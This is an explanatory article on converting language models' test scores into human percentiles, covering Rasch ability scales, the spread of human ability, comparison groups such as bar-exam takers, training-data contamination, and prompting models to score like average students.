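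Publishing test questions also causes a problem for this kind of research, because a language model may be trained on the questions and their answers. Fang and colleagues considered this unlikely for their TIMSS items, partly because none of the models recognised the items' identification codes. That is weak evidence, since a model could learn a question without its code. Fang and colleagues recommend that researchers work with test publishers, who could give them access to unpublished questions. The publishers could still use those questions in later tests, provided that the company running the model does not store them for training.

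## Turning a logit into a percentile

An ability estimate on a human scale becomes a percentile once an analyst knows what share of people fall below it. The analyst can count them in a sample of people who took the test, or assume that human ability follows a normal curve and calculate the share:

percentile = 100 × Φ((θ − μ) / σ)

Here μ is the average human ability and σ its standard deviation, both in the same units as θ. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above the mean. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.977. If people average 0.5 logits with a standard deviation of 1.2, a model at 1.7 is one standard deviation above the mean, which puts it at the 84th percentile.

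Counting the students below a model's θ gives its percentile without assuming a shape for the distribution. TIMSS makes this possible by releasing each student's answers and ability estimates. Fang and colleagues used these to draw each country's distribution, including its 5th and 95th percentiles. To find a model's percentile in one country, an analyst would add up the sampling weights of the students below the model's θ and divide by the total for all students in that country. The weights are needed because some sampled students represent more of the population than others.

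The count has its own sampling error. TIMSS chooses its samples so that the standard error of a country's mean is at most 0.035 standard deviations. About 4,000 students per country take part, but because students at the same school tend to resemble each other, the sample is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 800. With that precision, a percentile near 91 has a standard error of about one percentile point.

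### One logit is not one standard deviation

Some papers shorten the formula to 100 × Φ(θ). *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) does this for school tests. The shortcut is correct if the calibration gave the human population a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because θ is then the number of standard deviations above or below the human mean. If θ is in logits, the shortcut works only if human abilities happen to have a standard deviation of one logit.

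An analyst using the Rasch model cannot choose the standard deviation of human ability, because setting every discrimination to 1 has already fixed the unit. If people's abilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, a language model one logit above their average is only 0.67 standard deviations above it.

The table shows the percentile of a model one logit above the human average.

| Human standard deviation (logits) | Percentile |
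|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 |
| 1 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 69 |
| 4 | 60 |

The spread of human ability can be far from one logit. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, people's estimates had a standard deviation of 3.97 logits on a scale of computer skills and 2.88 on a scale of mobile-device skills. Language models given descriptions of people and prompted to answer as them averaged 2.4 logits above the human mean on the computer scale. Assuming a standard deviation of one logit would put that average at the 99th percentile, but using the actual 3.97 puts it at the 73rd. This percentile is approximate because the scale does not distinguish between people whose answers were all at its top or all at its bottom.

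The unit can also depend on the population the analyst assumes during calibration. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) tests this for a family of models closely related to the logistic ones. Using only the easier or harder half of the items moved the average ability estimate by less than 1.5%. Shifting the assumed population moved one examinee's estimate by 69% of the spread in scores, even though the examinee's answers stayed the same. Interpreting a θ from such a calibration therefore requires the mean and standard deviation of the assumed population.

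### What a pass rate leaves out

Many publishers release only each item's pass rate, the share of people who answered it correctly. The formula b = log((1 − p)/p) converts a pass rate p to the exact Rasch difficulty if everyone in the group has an ability of 0. If their abilities differ, the pass rate is an average over many points on the item's curve, and that average depends on how widely the abilities are spread.

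The size of the effect follows from writing the Rasch model another way. Suppose a person answers correctly when θ + ε is greater than b, where ε is random noise with a logistic distribution. The chance of success is then logistic(θ − b), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is the Rasch model.

Logistic noise closely resembles normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.7. *Detecting differentially methylated regions in bisulfite sequencing data using quasi-binomial mixed models* (2021), a paper on genetic data, uses the same substitution to derive an average success rate. If human ability is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then θ + ε is approximately normal too. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, σ² + 2.89, since 1.7² is 2.89. The pass rate is the chance that this sum exceeds b:

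p ≈ Φ(−b / √(σ² + 2.89))

Changing the normal curve back into a logistic one multiplies the number inside the brackets by 1.7:

p ≈ logistic(−b / √(1 + σ²/2.89))

Solving for the difficulty gives:

b ≈ √(1 + σ²/2.89) × log((1 − p)/p)

Wright and Stone (1999), in *Parameter Estimation*, use this correction in a method for calibrating Rasch items by hand, and add the sample's average ability if it is not 0. The approximation is also common outside testing. *Estimation of group means in generalized linear mixed models* (2019) uses 0.346σ², which is the same as σ²/2.89, and notes that the exact average has no closed form.

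The same pass rate thus implies a different difficulty for each value of σ. Adding more items does not solve this, because a hundred items give a hundred equations but leave 101 unknowns, the hundred difficulties and σ. The variation in pass rates between items cannot replace σ either, because it describes how much the items differ, while σ describes how much the people differ.

The missing information is how often the same people succeed on several items. Suppose 70% of people answer each of two items correctly. If everyone had the same ability, 49% would answer both correctly. The figure is about 52% if σ is 1 and 55% if σ is 1.5, because able people tend to succeed on both. These joint successes can be counted from each person's answers but not from pass rates. Wright and Stone estimate σ from the spread of people's total scores, which is wider when the same people tend to succeed on several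 items.

The approximation itself causes only small errors. For an average ability one logit above the item's difficulty and σ = 1, *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (Holmes, Arps and Reale, 2026) gives a pass rate of 69.7%, while the formula gives 70.3%. Linacre recommends replacing 2.89 with 2.65 when the expected success rate is above 70%, which here gives a slightly closer 70.1%.

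### A model that scores 90% where people score 70%

Suppose a language model correctly answers 90% of a set of equally difficult items, and 70% of people answer each item correctly. The model's log odds of success are log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, so its ability is 2.20 logits above the items' difficulty. Without the correction, the difficulty is log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. The model's ability θ is then −0.85 + 2.20 = 1.35, which is at the 91st percentile if σ is 1.

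The corrected results depend on σ:

| Human standard deviation σ | Item difficulty b | Model's θ | Model's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.88 | 1.31 | Over 99 |
| 1 | −0.98 | 1.21 | 89 |
| 1.5 | −1.13 | 1.07 | 76 |
| 2 | −1.31 | 0.89 | 67 |
| 4 | −2.17 | 0.03 | 50 |

Correcting the difficulty lowers the model's percentile by only two points when σ is 1. The human spread matters far more, since raising σ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the percentile by another 13 points. Every row is consistent with the model scoring 90% and people averaging 70%.

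In the last row, the model scores 20 percentage points above the human average but is only at the median. Human ability varies so widely here that many people answer nearly everything correctly and a minority answer nearly everything incorrectly. The minority pulls the average down to 70%, but a person of average ability would score 90%, the same as the model. Comparing a model's accuracy with average human accuracy therefore doesn't even show whether the model is ahead of most people.

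### Uncertainty in the percentile

The model's ability estimate also has a standard error. If the test had 70 of these items and the model answered 63 correctly, the information would be 70 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 6.3 and the standard error about 0.4 logits. For the uncorrected θ of 1.35, the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 2.13. If σ is 1, that interval corresponds to roughly the 71st to the 98th percentile.

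The interval extends 20 percentile points below the estimate but only 7 above it. Converting the standard error into percentile points would lose this asymmetry. Near θ = 1.35, the standard error of 0.4 logits equals about 6.4 percentile points, so an interval of two standard errors either side would extend to the 104th percentile. Analysts should calculate the interval in logits and then convert its endpoints.

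With the corrected difficulty and σ = 1.5, the interval runs from the 57th to the 89th percentile. This excludes the shortcut's estimate, the 91st percentile, so a wrong value for σ can matter more than the limited number of items. Four times as many items would halve the standard error and narrow the uncorrected interval to the 83rd–96th percentiles, but would not correct σ.

An interval for θ alone leaves out uncertainty about the human distribution. If σ comes from a small sample, or from another test that measures something similar, the analyst should repeat the conversion with a range of plausible values of σ and report the results together.

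### Percentile gains and averages

The effect of one logit on the percentile depends on how many people are in the stretch of the scale that it covers. If σ is 1, a model that improves one logit at a time moves as follows:

| θ | Percentile | Gain from the previous logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – |
| 1 | 84.1 | 34.1 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 99.87 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 99.997 | 0.13 |

A chart of percentiles over time would show progress almost stopping after the second logit, though each improvement was the same size on the ability scale. Near the median, a small gain in ability would look large.

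Averaging percentiles runs into the same problem. A model at the 75th percentile in both mathematics and reading has about the same average as one at the 50th in mathematics and the 99.9th in reading. In standard deviations, however, the first model averages 0.67 above the human mean and the second averages 1.5. The percentile scale compresses the second model's lead in reading, so that lead adds little to its average percentile.

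Even random error lowers the average percentile of a strong model, because an underestimate of ability lowers the percentile more than an equally large overestimate raises it. If repeated estimates vary around θ = 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.4, their percentiles average about 89.5, although 1.35 corresponds to 91. An analyst with several estimates of the same ability should combine them in logits and convert the result once, as Fang and colleagues did with their eleven estimates before comparing a model with students.

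Combining different subjects takes one more step, because people's averages over two subjects vary less than their scores in one. If scores in each subject have a standard deviation of 1 and ability in the two subjects has a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the average is 0.92. An average of 1.5 is at the 95th percentile of people's averages, while a score of 1.5 in a single subject is at the 93rd.

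### The spread of estimates and the spread of ability

The standard deviation of people's ability estimates is a poor substitute for σ, even when everyone's answers are available. Estimates from a short test contain error, and if that error is unrelated to ability, the variance of the estimates is the variance of true ability plus the variance of the error. Testing more people does not remove this excess, which only a longer or better-targeted test can reduce.

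Wu (2004), in *Plausible Values*, measured the effect in a simulation. Wu drew 300 students from a population with a variance of 1, gave them a 20-item test, and repeated the exercise ten times. The maximum likelihood estimates had an average variance of 1.45. The EAP estimates had a variance of only 0.78, because their prior pulls everyone towards the mean. Applying the normal formula with these variances changes the percentile of a model at θ = 1.35:

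| Human distribution | Variance | Model's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| True ability | 1.00 | 91 |
| Maximum likelihood estimates | 1.45 | 87 |
| EAP estimates | 0.78 | 94 |
| Plausible values | 1.00 | 91 |

Plausible values, in the last row, are random draws from the range of abilities a student might have. Large surveys use them to describe populations. Surveys such as NAEP need them because each student answers only a small part of the test. *Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments* (Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez, 2024) says the eighth-grade mathematics assessment has about 150 items, which would take around five hours to answer. Students typically spend an hour on the questions. According to *Estimation of Population and Student Group Distributions*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, each student answers too few items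 for reliable individual scores.

The survey first estimates the item parameters. It then uses marginal maximum likelihood to estimate how ability is related to students' backgrounds, including their questionnaire answers. This method finds the population that makes the whole set of test answers most probable, without first giving each student a score. The survey then combines each student's test answers with their background to get a posterior distribution for that student's ability, and draws several values at random from it. NAEP draws twenty per student, according to NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values*, while many international surveys have used five.

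Students with the same answers and background differ in true ability, but they all get the same EAP estimate. Using random draws instead of this best estimate restores the variation. *What can we learn from plausible values* gives the formal result that draws from the correct posteriors have the same distribution as ability in the population. In practice, the posteriors depend on an assumed population model, so a poor model can distort the draws.

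Von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, tested plausible values and weighted likelihood estimates on 4,000 simulated students, half from families of high socioeconomic status and half from families of low. On an eight-item test, the true 90th percentile in the high-status group was 1.63. The estimate from plausible values was 1.58, and the estimate from weighted likelihood estimates was 1.87. A model with an ability of 1.7 would belong in the top tenth of this group, but the cutoff from weighted likelihood estimates would exclude it.

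To find a model's percentile in such a survey, an analyst calculates the weighted share of students below the model's θ in each set of plausible values, then averages those shares across the sets. Averaging each student's plausible values first would save work but shrink the distribution again. In the eight-item simulation, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.97 to 0.88.

The language model should get an ordinary ability estimate with its standard error, rather than plausible values. The survey draws plausible values from posteriors that use facts such as a student's family background, and a language model has no equivalent. Jewsbury and colleagues warn against treating plausible values as individual scores even for students, because background information is not part of what the test measures.

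### Percentiles for a perfect score

If a model answers every item correctly, maximum likelihood puts its ability at infinity and its percentile at 100. Other methods give finite estimates, but these depend on the prior or correction and on the number of items. The table applies these methods to a Rasch test, assuming σ = 1. Every item's difficulty is two logits below the average human ability, so an average person answers 88% correctly.

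| Items, all correct | Percentile from MAP, standard normal prior | Percentile from weighted likelihood | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 85 | 17 |
| 40 | 91 | 99 | 71 |
| 100 | 97 | 99.95 | 93 |

The lower limit is the percentile at which a test taker would have a 5% chance of answering everything correctly. It is the only column computed from the model's answers without a prior or a correction. A perfect score on ten such items is weak evidence of high ability, since someone at the 17th percentile would achieve it 5% of the time. A perfect score on 100 items is much stronger evidence, but it sets no upper limit on the model's ability.

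Real populations supply different priors, and the choice of prior can change the percentile substantially. In a simulation by von Davier and colleagues, students with perfect scores on the eight-item test had an average true ability of 1.43 in the high-status group and 0.71 in the low-status group, though the second average comes from only 17 students. These abilities are at about the 92nd and 76th percentiles of the whole population. Knowing a student's group makes the estimate more accurate, but a language model belongs to neither group, so its answers give no reason to choose one percentile over the other.

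Ranking by raw scores avoids a prior, but the percentile still depends on the length of the test. In the same simulation, 312 of the 4,000 students had full marks on the eight-item test and 107 did on a 16-item test. If the percentile rank counts only people with lower scores, a model with full marks would be at the 92nd percentile on the shorter test and the 97th on the longer one. If it also counts all the ties, the model would be at the 100th on both.

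### Beyond the best people

Near the top of the scale, a sample has too few people to estimate a model's percentile precisely by counting. If a model ranks above everyone in a simple random sample of 4,000 people, the 95% lower limit on its percentile is about 99.93. If the sample is only as precise as a simple random sample of 800, as some TIMSS samples are, the limit is about 99.6. In either case, we cannot tell from the data whether one person in ten thousand is better than the model or nobody is.

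The normal formula still gives a percentile, but only by assuming the shape of the tail. For a model four standard deviations above the mean, it implies that about one person in 32,000 has higher ability. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation implies about one in 1,400. Between the median and the 90th percentile, the two distributions differ by only a few percentile points, so both may fit data from ordinary test takers fairly well.

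Item curves need extrapolation too. A calibration on eighth-graders shows how success rises with ability within their range, but gives almost no evidence about someone far above it. The usual item response models assume that success approaches 100% as ability increases. But if one item in fifty has a faulty answer key, a language model that answers every item correctly will be marked correct on only about 98% of them. Treating those lost marks as a lack of ability can lower its estimated θ by several logits.

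Models released by early 2025 were already clustered near the top of school tests. Srivatsa and colleagues gave eleven models 82 mathematics questions written for fourth-graders, aged about nine or ten. Six answered between 75 and 78 correctly, and their calculated percentiles ranged from 98.9 to 99.8. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest percentile of the six, behind a general-purpose model with only seven billion parameters, but the six scores differ by at most three questions, which is too few to establish that order.

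The strongest models of 2026 are far better at mathematics, which makes the problem worse. Suppose two models have abilities five and six logits above the difficulty of every item on an 88-item school test. They would average 0.6 and 0.2 errors, and each would be more likely than not to get a perfect score. Telling them apart reliably would take more than 2,000 such items, even though the stronger model's odds of success on each item are 2.72 times as high.

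Mistakes in the test would easily hide such a difference. Fang and colleagues note that GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, has an error rate of less than 2%. That is low for such a collection, but at 2%, an 88-item test would have about 1.8 faulty items. A model could lose three times as many marks to those items as to its own errors.

Recalibrating the items on the strongest models would not restore the lost information. An item that every respondent answers correctly has no finite difficulty, just as a respondent with a perfect score has no finite ability. Wright and Douglas, in *Best Procedures For Sample-Free Item Analysis*, point out that no estimation procedure works on data that contain either, and give a way to remove such items and respondents before calibration. On a school test taken only by strong models, this step could remove most of the items.

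Harder questions can separate the models again, but they do not produce finer percentiles among schoolchildren. If almost no eighth-grader can answer the questions, nearly all eighth-graders score close to zero, and every strong model scores above nearly all of them. The models may then be several logits apart on the ability scale and still share a percentile above 99.

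## Which people the percentile refers to

A score's percentile depends on the group of people it is compared with, so a percentile means little until we know which group that is. On the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers shared by many US states, a score of 300 out of 400 is at about the 90th percentile of people who took a February exam, the 70th of people who took a July one, the 64th of first-time takers and the 48th of those who passed. Martínez (2024) made these estimates in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, while checking a widely repeated percentile for GPT-4.

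### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 298 on a simulated bar exam, at about the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th. Half of the exam's points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest from six essays and two longer tasks in which candidates use supplied materials to write documents such as legal memos.

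The percentile was hard to check because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. OpenAI cited score distributions for other exams, but Martínez found nothing about the bar exam in them.

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), legal researchers who had run the test for OpenAI, report an average score of 297 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. In a footnote to the March 2023 draft, they place GPT-4 near the 90th percentile, using a chart "generally available online" from a recent exam. The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

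Most people who take the exam in February failed in July and are trying again, so they are not typical candidates. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July.

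Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three other groups. A 2018 chart from Illinois puts GPT-4's score at the 68th percentile of July candidates. But about 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated the scores of first-time takers alone.

Nobody publishes that distribution, so Martínez assumed a normal curve. First-time takers average 143.8 out of 200 on the multiple-choice questions. The examiners scale the written part to have about the same average, which gives a total of 287.6. Martínez then worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time takers who passed there:

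σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average score, and z is the point on a standard normal curve that has the failing share of candidates below it. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation (σ) of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

The third group was first-time takers who passed, the closest of the three to practising lawyers. Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of every 100 first-time takers, 31 score below 270 and 62 score below GPT-4. So of the 69 who pass, 31 (62 minus 31) score below GPT-4, which puts it at the 45th percentile. The figure for GPT-4 in the paper's abstract is the 48th percentile, but that is the percentile for a score of 300.

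| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last two rows are approximate. Combining New York's pass rate with a national average assumes that New York's candidates are typical. The 15th percentile for written work is also probably a little low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on that part, but people can pass with weak essays if they do well on the multiple-choice questions. If scores on the two halves correlate at 0.8, GPT-4 would be at about the 18th percentile.

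But errors like these could not make the original figure correct. For GPT-4's score of 298 to be at the 90th percentile of first-time takers, the standard deviation of their scores would have to be about 8 points rather than 35. GPT-4 was still a large improvement over GPT-3.5, which Martínez puts at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers.

### How reliable was the score?

All of these percentiles depend on GPT-4 having really earned 298 points. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice half of the score, giving GPT-4 the questions 50 times and getting an average of 75.6% correct, compared with 75.7% in the original study.

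The marks for written work are less certain. Official graders use a detailed guide for each question and practise on a shared set of 30 anonymous essays until they agree on the marks. In the study by Katz and colleagues, two of the researchers, a law professor and a lawyer, marked GPT-4's answers, knowing that a language model had written them. They compared them with good answers from real candidates that state bars publish, but Martínez points out that nobody knows what marks those answers received.

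They may have been generous. OpenAI put both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading. They say they debated each mark and tried to err on the low side, and that other people who looked at a selection of the answers rated them at least as highly. They consider any errors unlikely to change the paper's conclusions.

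That is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 passed, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. It is a weaker defence of a percentile, which can change a lot with a few points. Martínez calculates that taking 9 points off GPT-4's score on the written part would move it from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that part.

Katz and Bommarito also defended the 90th percentile itself. In May 2023, after Martínez posted a first version of the critique, they called the figure conservative in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with people who took the exam before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning.

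Martínez's main objection holds despite both reasons. Higher essay marks would raise GPT-4's score, and weaker recent candidates would raise its percentile somewhat, but the February group would still consist mostly of people who had already failed.

### When many people get the same mark

Ties are fairly rare on the bar exam because it has a 400-point scale. They are much more common on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take in college-level subjects, because there are only five possible marks. GPT-4 got a 5 in AP Biology, the highest mark, but OpenAI's chart puts it at the 85th percentile because 15% of students also get a 5 and OpenAI counts only students with lower marks. Under this rule, nobody can be above the 85th percentile in AP Biology. Counting half of the ties would put GPT-4 between the 92nd and 93rd percentiles.

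OpenAI's table gives the whole range for each mark:

| AP exam | GPT-4's mark | Percentile range |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Science | 5 | 91–100 |
| Biology | 5 | 85–100 |
| Microeconomics | 5 | 82–100 |
| Chemistry | 4 | 71–88 |
| Calculus BC | 4 | 43–59 |
| English Language | 2 | 14–44 |

GPT-4 got the top mark in both environmental science and microeconomics, so the nine-point gap between the lower ends of its percentile ranges is there only because fewer students get a 5 in environmental science. The gap between chemistry and Calculus BC is even larger, though GPT-4 got a 4 in both. Calculus BC is an advanced course that probably attracts strong students, who push up the marks.

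Coarse marks can also make progress look sudden. GPT-3.5 got a 4 in biology, which put the lower end of its percentile range at 62. GPT-4 got a 5, which raised the lower end to 85. A model that improved without reaching the next mark would keep the same percentile range.

### Effort, time and help

People's scores depend on how hard they try, and most bar candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. In the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares these candidates to someone who has to run a mile in seven minutes for a military fitness test and might be able to run much faster, but has no reason to train for it. GPT-4's percentile among people who passed may therefore be higher than it would be if those people had tried to score as high as they could.

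Low effort can be a bigger problem in surveys. NAEP, the American school survey, doesn't give students individual scores, so some may not try very hard. A model would then get a higher percentile than it would against the same students taking an exam that mattered to them.

Bar candidates also work under time pressure. They have an average of 1 minute 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question, 30 minutes for each essay and 90 minutes for each longer task, and the whole exam takes 12 hours over two days. Many would presumably write better essays with more time. A language model doesn't get tired or run out of time in the same way, so part of its advantage over people may come from the exam's length and time limits. Counting that part is reasonable when comparing exam performance but misleading when comparing understanding of the law.

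GPT-4 got the written questions in a slightly different form from the human candidates. Katz and colleagues split each question into its parts and gave GPT-4 one part at a time, after finding that this produced more detailed answers. They also made small edits so that each part was a complete sentence. Human candidates get all the parts together and have to divide their time between them.

The instructions made a large difference too. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions with a bare request to answer them, and then with carefully designed instructions that included sample questions and answers:

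| | Bare request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70.9% | 79.5% |
| Scaled score out of 200 | 150 | 164 |
| Percentile, July candidates | 70 | 95 |
| Percentile, first-time takers | 64 | 87 |
| Percentile, those who passed | 48 | 82 |

Changing the instructions shifted GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers by 23 points. It isn't obvious which condition is fairer. Most candidates take preparation courses, so giving a model sample questions seems reasonable, but a user who just asks a legal question gets something closer to the condition without sample questions.

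Candidates also have to work without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively had its books open because training had stored so much text in its parameters. This seems too strong, since GPT-4 could not look anything up during the test and candidates also answer from what they have learned. The objection would be much stronger for a model that could search the web, because its percentile would compare it with people who were not allowed to.

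### Old norms and familiar questions

The people in the comparison group may have taken the test years before the model did. GPT-4 answered essay questions from July 2022, but the Illinois charts date from 2018 and 2019. For the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two American mathematics competitions for school students, OpenAI used score distributions from November 2021 because those for 2022 were not available. A gap of a year probably matters little. Over longer periods, changes in teaching or in who takes the test can move the average, and the same score then gets a different percentile.

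The questions may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI checked by searching the training text for three random 50-character pieces of each question, and it found none of the bar exam questions. This method can miss reworded questions, so the result is good evidence against exact copies but weaker evidence against close variants.

OpenAI did find questions from several other exams. When it found some, it scored GPT-4 both with and without them and reported the lower result. Their effect was inconsistent:

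| Multiple-choice questions | Share found in training data | Correct, found questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| AP English Literature | 82% | 76% | 60% |

On the LSAT, the law school admission test, GPT-4 did worse on the questions that were in its training data. Leaving them out would have raised its score from the 88th to the 97th percentile. Those questions may have been harder. In English literature, it did better on the questions in its training data, but only ten others were left for comparison, so the difference could easily be chance. Measuring the effect of exposure properly would require new questions of known difficulty that could not have been in any model's training data.

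### Random samples, volunteers and experts

Exam candidates are a selected group, which can make a model look weak as well as strong. Nearly everyone who takes the bar exam has spent years studying law. GPT-4 scored below the median of those who passed, but almost any group of ordinary adults would have scored far lower than GPT-4. To describe a whole population, researchers have to test a random sample of it, as TIMSS does with its national samples of students. Even these samples describe only one age group in school, so a model at the 95th percentile of eighth-graders may be far from the 95th percentile of adults.

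Contest ratings have the same limitation. Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates people by how they perform against other contestants. Many contestants practise regularly, so the average one is probably much better at these problems than the average programmer. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a rating of 392, which is below the 5th percentile of contestants.

The rating also depended heavily on how OpenAI calculated it. OpenAI used ten contests with about six problems each, allowed ten attempts at each problem, simulated every contest 100 times and averaged the results. The average was 392, but GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations, which gave it a rating of 0, and reached about 1,300 in one contest.

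Many AI researchers recruit crowd workers through online platforms that pay per task. This is a cheap way to collect thousands of answers, but the workers choose to take part, and they may differ from the general population in age, education and experience with tests. They also have a reason to rush if they earn the same amount for careless answers, and some may use a chatbot. Researchers can adjust for age and education if they record them, but lack of effort is much harder to correct for.

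Experts are a better comparison for specialised questions, but they are expensive, so studies often have only a few. Suppose a model scores higher than every expert on a panel. If the panel is a random sample of all such experts, its size limits what we can conclude:

| Experts on the panel | 95% lower limit on the model's percentile |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37 |
| 10 | 74 |
| 30 | 90 |
| 100 | 97 |

With three experts, like the physicians in the medical ethics study, even a model at the 37th percentile would have a 5% chance of beating all of them. Asking the same experts more questions would measure them more precisely but would not show how they compare with their colleagues. Real panels are also rarely random, since researchers tend to recruit people they know or who have time to spare.

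### The top 1% in Brazil

More recent percentile claims raise the same issues. Taschetto and Fileto found that OpenAI's o3 scored in the top 1% on Brazil's university entrance exam, a result with a much firmer basis than GPT-4's 90th percentile. The comparison group was hundreds of thousands of candidates who had taken the same exams, so sampling error is negligible and the norms are not out of date. University places were at stake, so the candidates also had good reason to do their best.

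The weakness of this comparison is that the questions were already public, so o3's training data could easily have included them with their answers. Using an exam held after a model's training ended would remove most of this doubt.

The result also compares o3 with a broad group of applicants. People competing for the most selective university courses would be a harder comparison. An analyst could use the published records of candidates' answers to compare o3 with only the strongest tenth of them. A model exactly at the 99th percentile of all candidates would be at the 90th percentile of that group.

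## Normative bands and the match to a school grade

People usually quote a percentile to show how far ahead a model is, but some researchers want a model that scores like an ordinary student. They could use it to try out new test questions before real students see them, or to stand in for a student when testing tutoring software. To decide whether a model is close enough, researchers can set a normative band, a range of scores around the human average that counts as typical of the group. They call a model "aligned" with that group if its score falls inside the band.

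Srivatsa and colleagues set such bands for American school grades. The percentiles they attach to the bands are wrong, and even with the right percentiles, a score inside a band is weak evidence that a model resembles a student.

### Eleven models and 489 questions

The questions come from NAEP, the American school survey, which tests students in grades 4, 8 and 12. Srivatsa and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions without diagrams or tables, so that a model's ability to read images would not affect the comparison.

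| Subject | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82 | 106 | 61 | 249 |
| Reading | 101 | 72 | 67 | 240 |

NAEP publishes the share of students who chose each option. The researchers converted the share who answered correctly into a Rasch difficulty, without correcting for the spread of student ability. They kept these difficulties fixed, estimated each model's θ by maximum likelihood and reported 100 × Φ(θ) as its percentile, which treats one logit as one standard deviation. On their scale, the average student in each grade has a θ of 0 and is at the 50th percentile.

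The eleven models ranged from small open ones, such as Mistral-7B, to OpenAI's o3-mini. SocraticLM and Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro had extra training for teaching, and Qwen2.5-Math had extra training in mathematics. Each model answered the questions after a plain request, and then again with three prompts to act as an average student in the relevant grade. The shortest prompt only assigned the role. A longer one added that the model's reasoning, knowledge and mistakes should fit the grade. With the longest, the model had to consider whether an average student would probably get the question right, then answer correctly if so and otherwise pick the wrong answer that such a student would most likely choose.

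The paper gives one prompted result per model and test, apparently from whichever prompt brought the model's average percentile in that subject closest to 50. Here are the results for six of the models, with the percentile after a plain request before each arrow and the prompted percentile after it:

| Model | Maths 4 | Maths 8 | Maths 12 | Reading 4 | Reading 8 | Reading 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
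| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 95.1 → 99.3 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 86.7 → 86.8 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.8 → 75.3 | 99.7 → 93.6 | 98.9 → 98.4 | 99.9 → 24.5 | 94.9 → 53.3 | 65.1 → 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 98.2 → 7.8 | 77.9 → 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 99.8 → 70.7 | 98.5 → 96.1 | 97.8 → 97.8 | 72.0 → 69.9 | 36.5 → 29.4 | 43.4 → 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 98.2 → 65.9 | 68.3 → 43.4 |
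| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 63.7 → 57.8 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 84.8 → 69.1 | 83.9 → 55.5 |

Telling o3-mini to act as an average student made almost no difference to its score, which stayed far above the median. The same instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score too much. In grade 4 reading, it fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th, barely above the 4.1 that random guessing gets.

Some good matches come from a model's limited ability rather than from imitation. Qwen2.5-Math was at 43.4 in grade 12 reading with or without the instruction, because its reading ability was mediocre. Srivatsa and colleagues say that weak models like this may match students only incidentally. LearnLM's results show that extra training for teaching didn't reliably help.

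Across the eleven models and six tests, the average distance from the 50th percentile fell from about 36 points to 27. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student on all six tests. Kochmar, who co-wrote the study, told Education Week (2025) that the answer to its main question is "in many cases, no".

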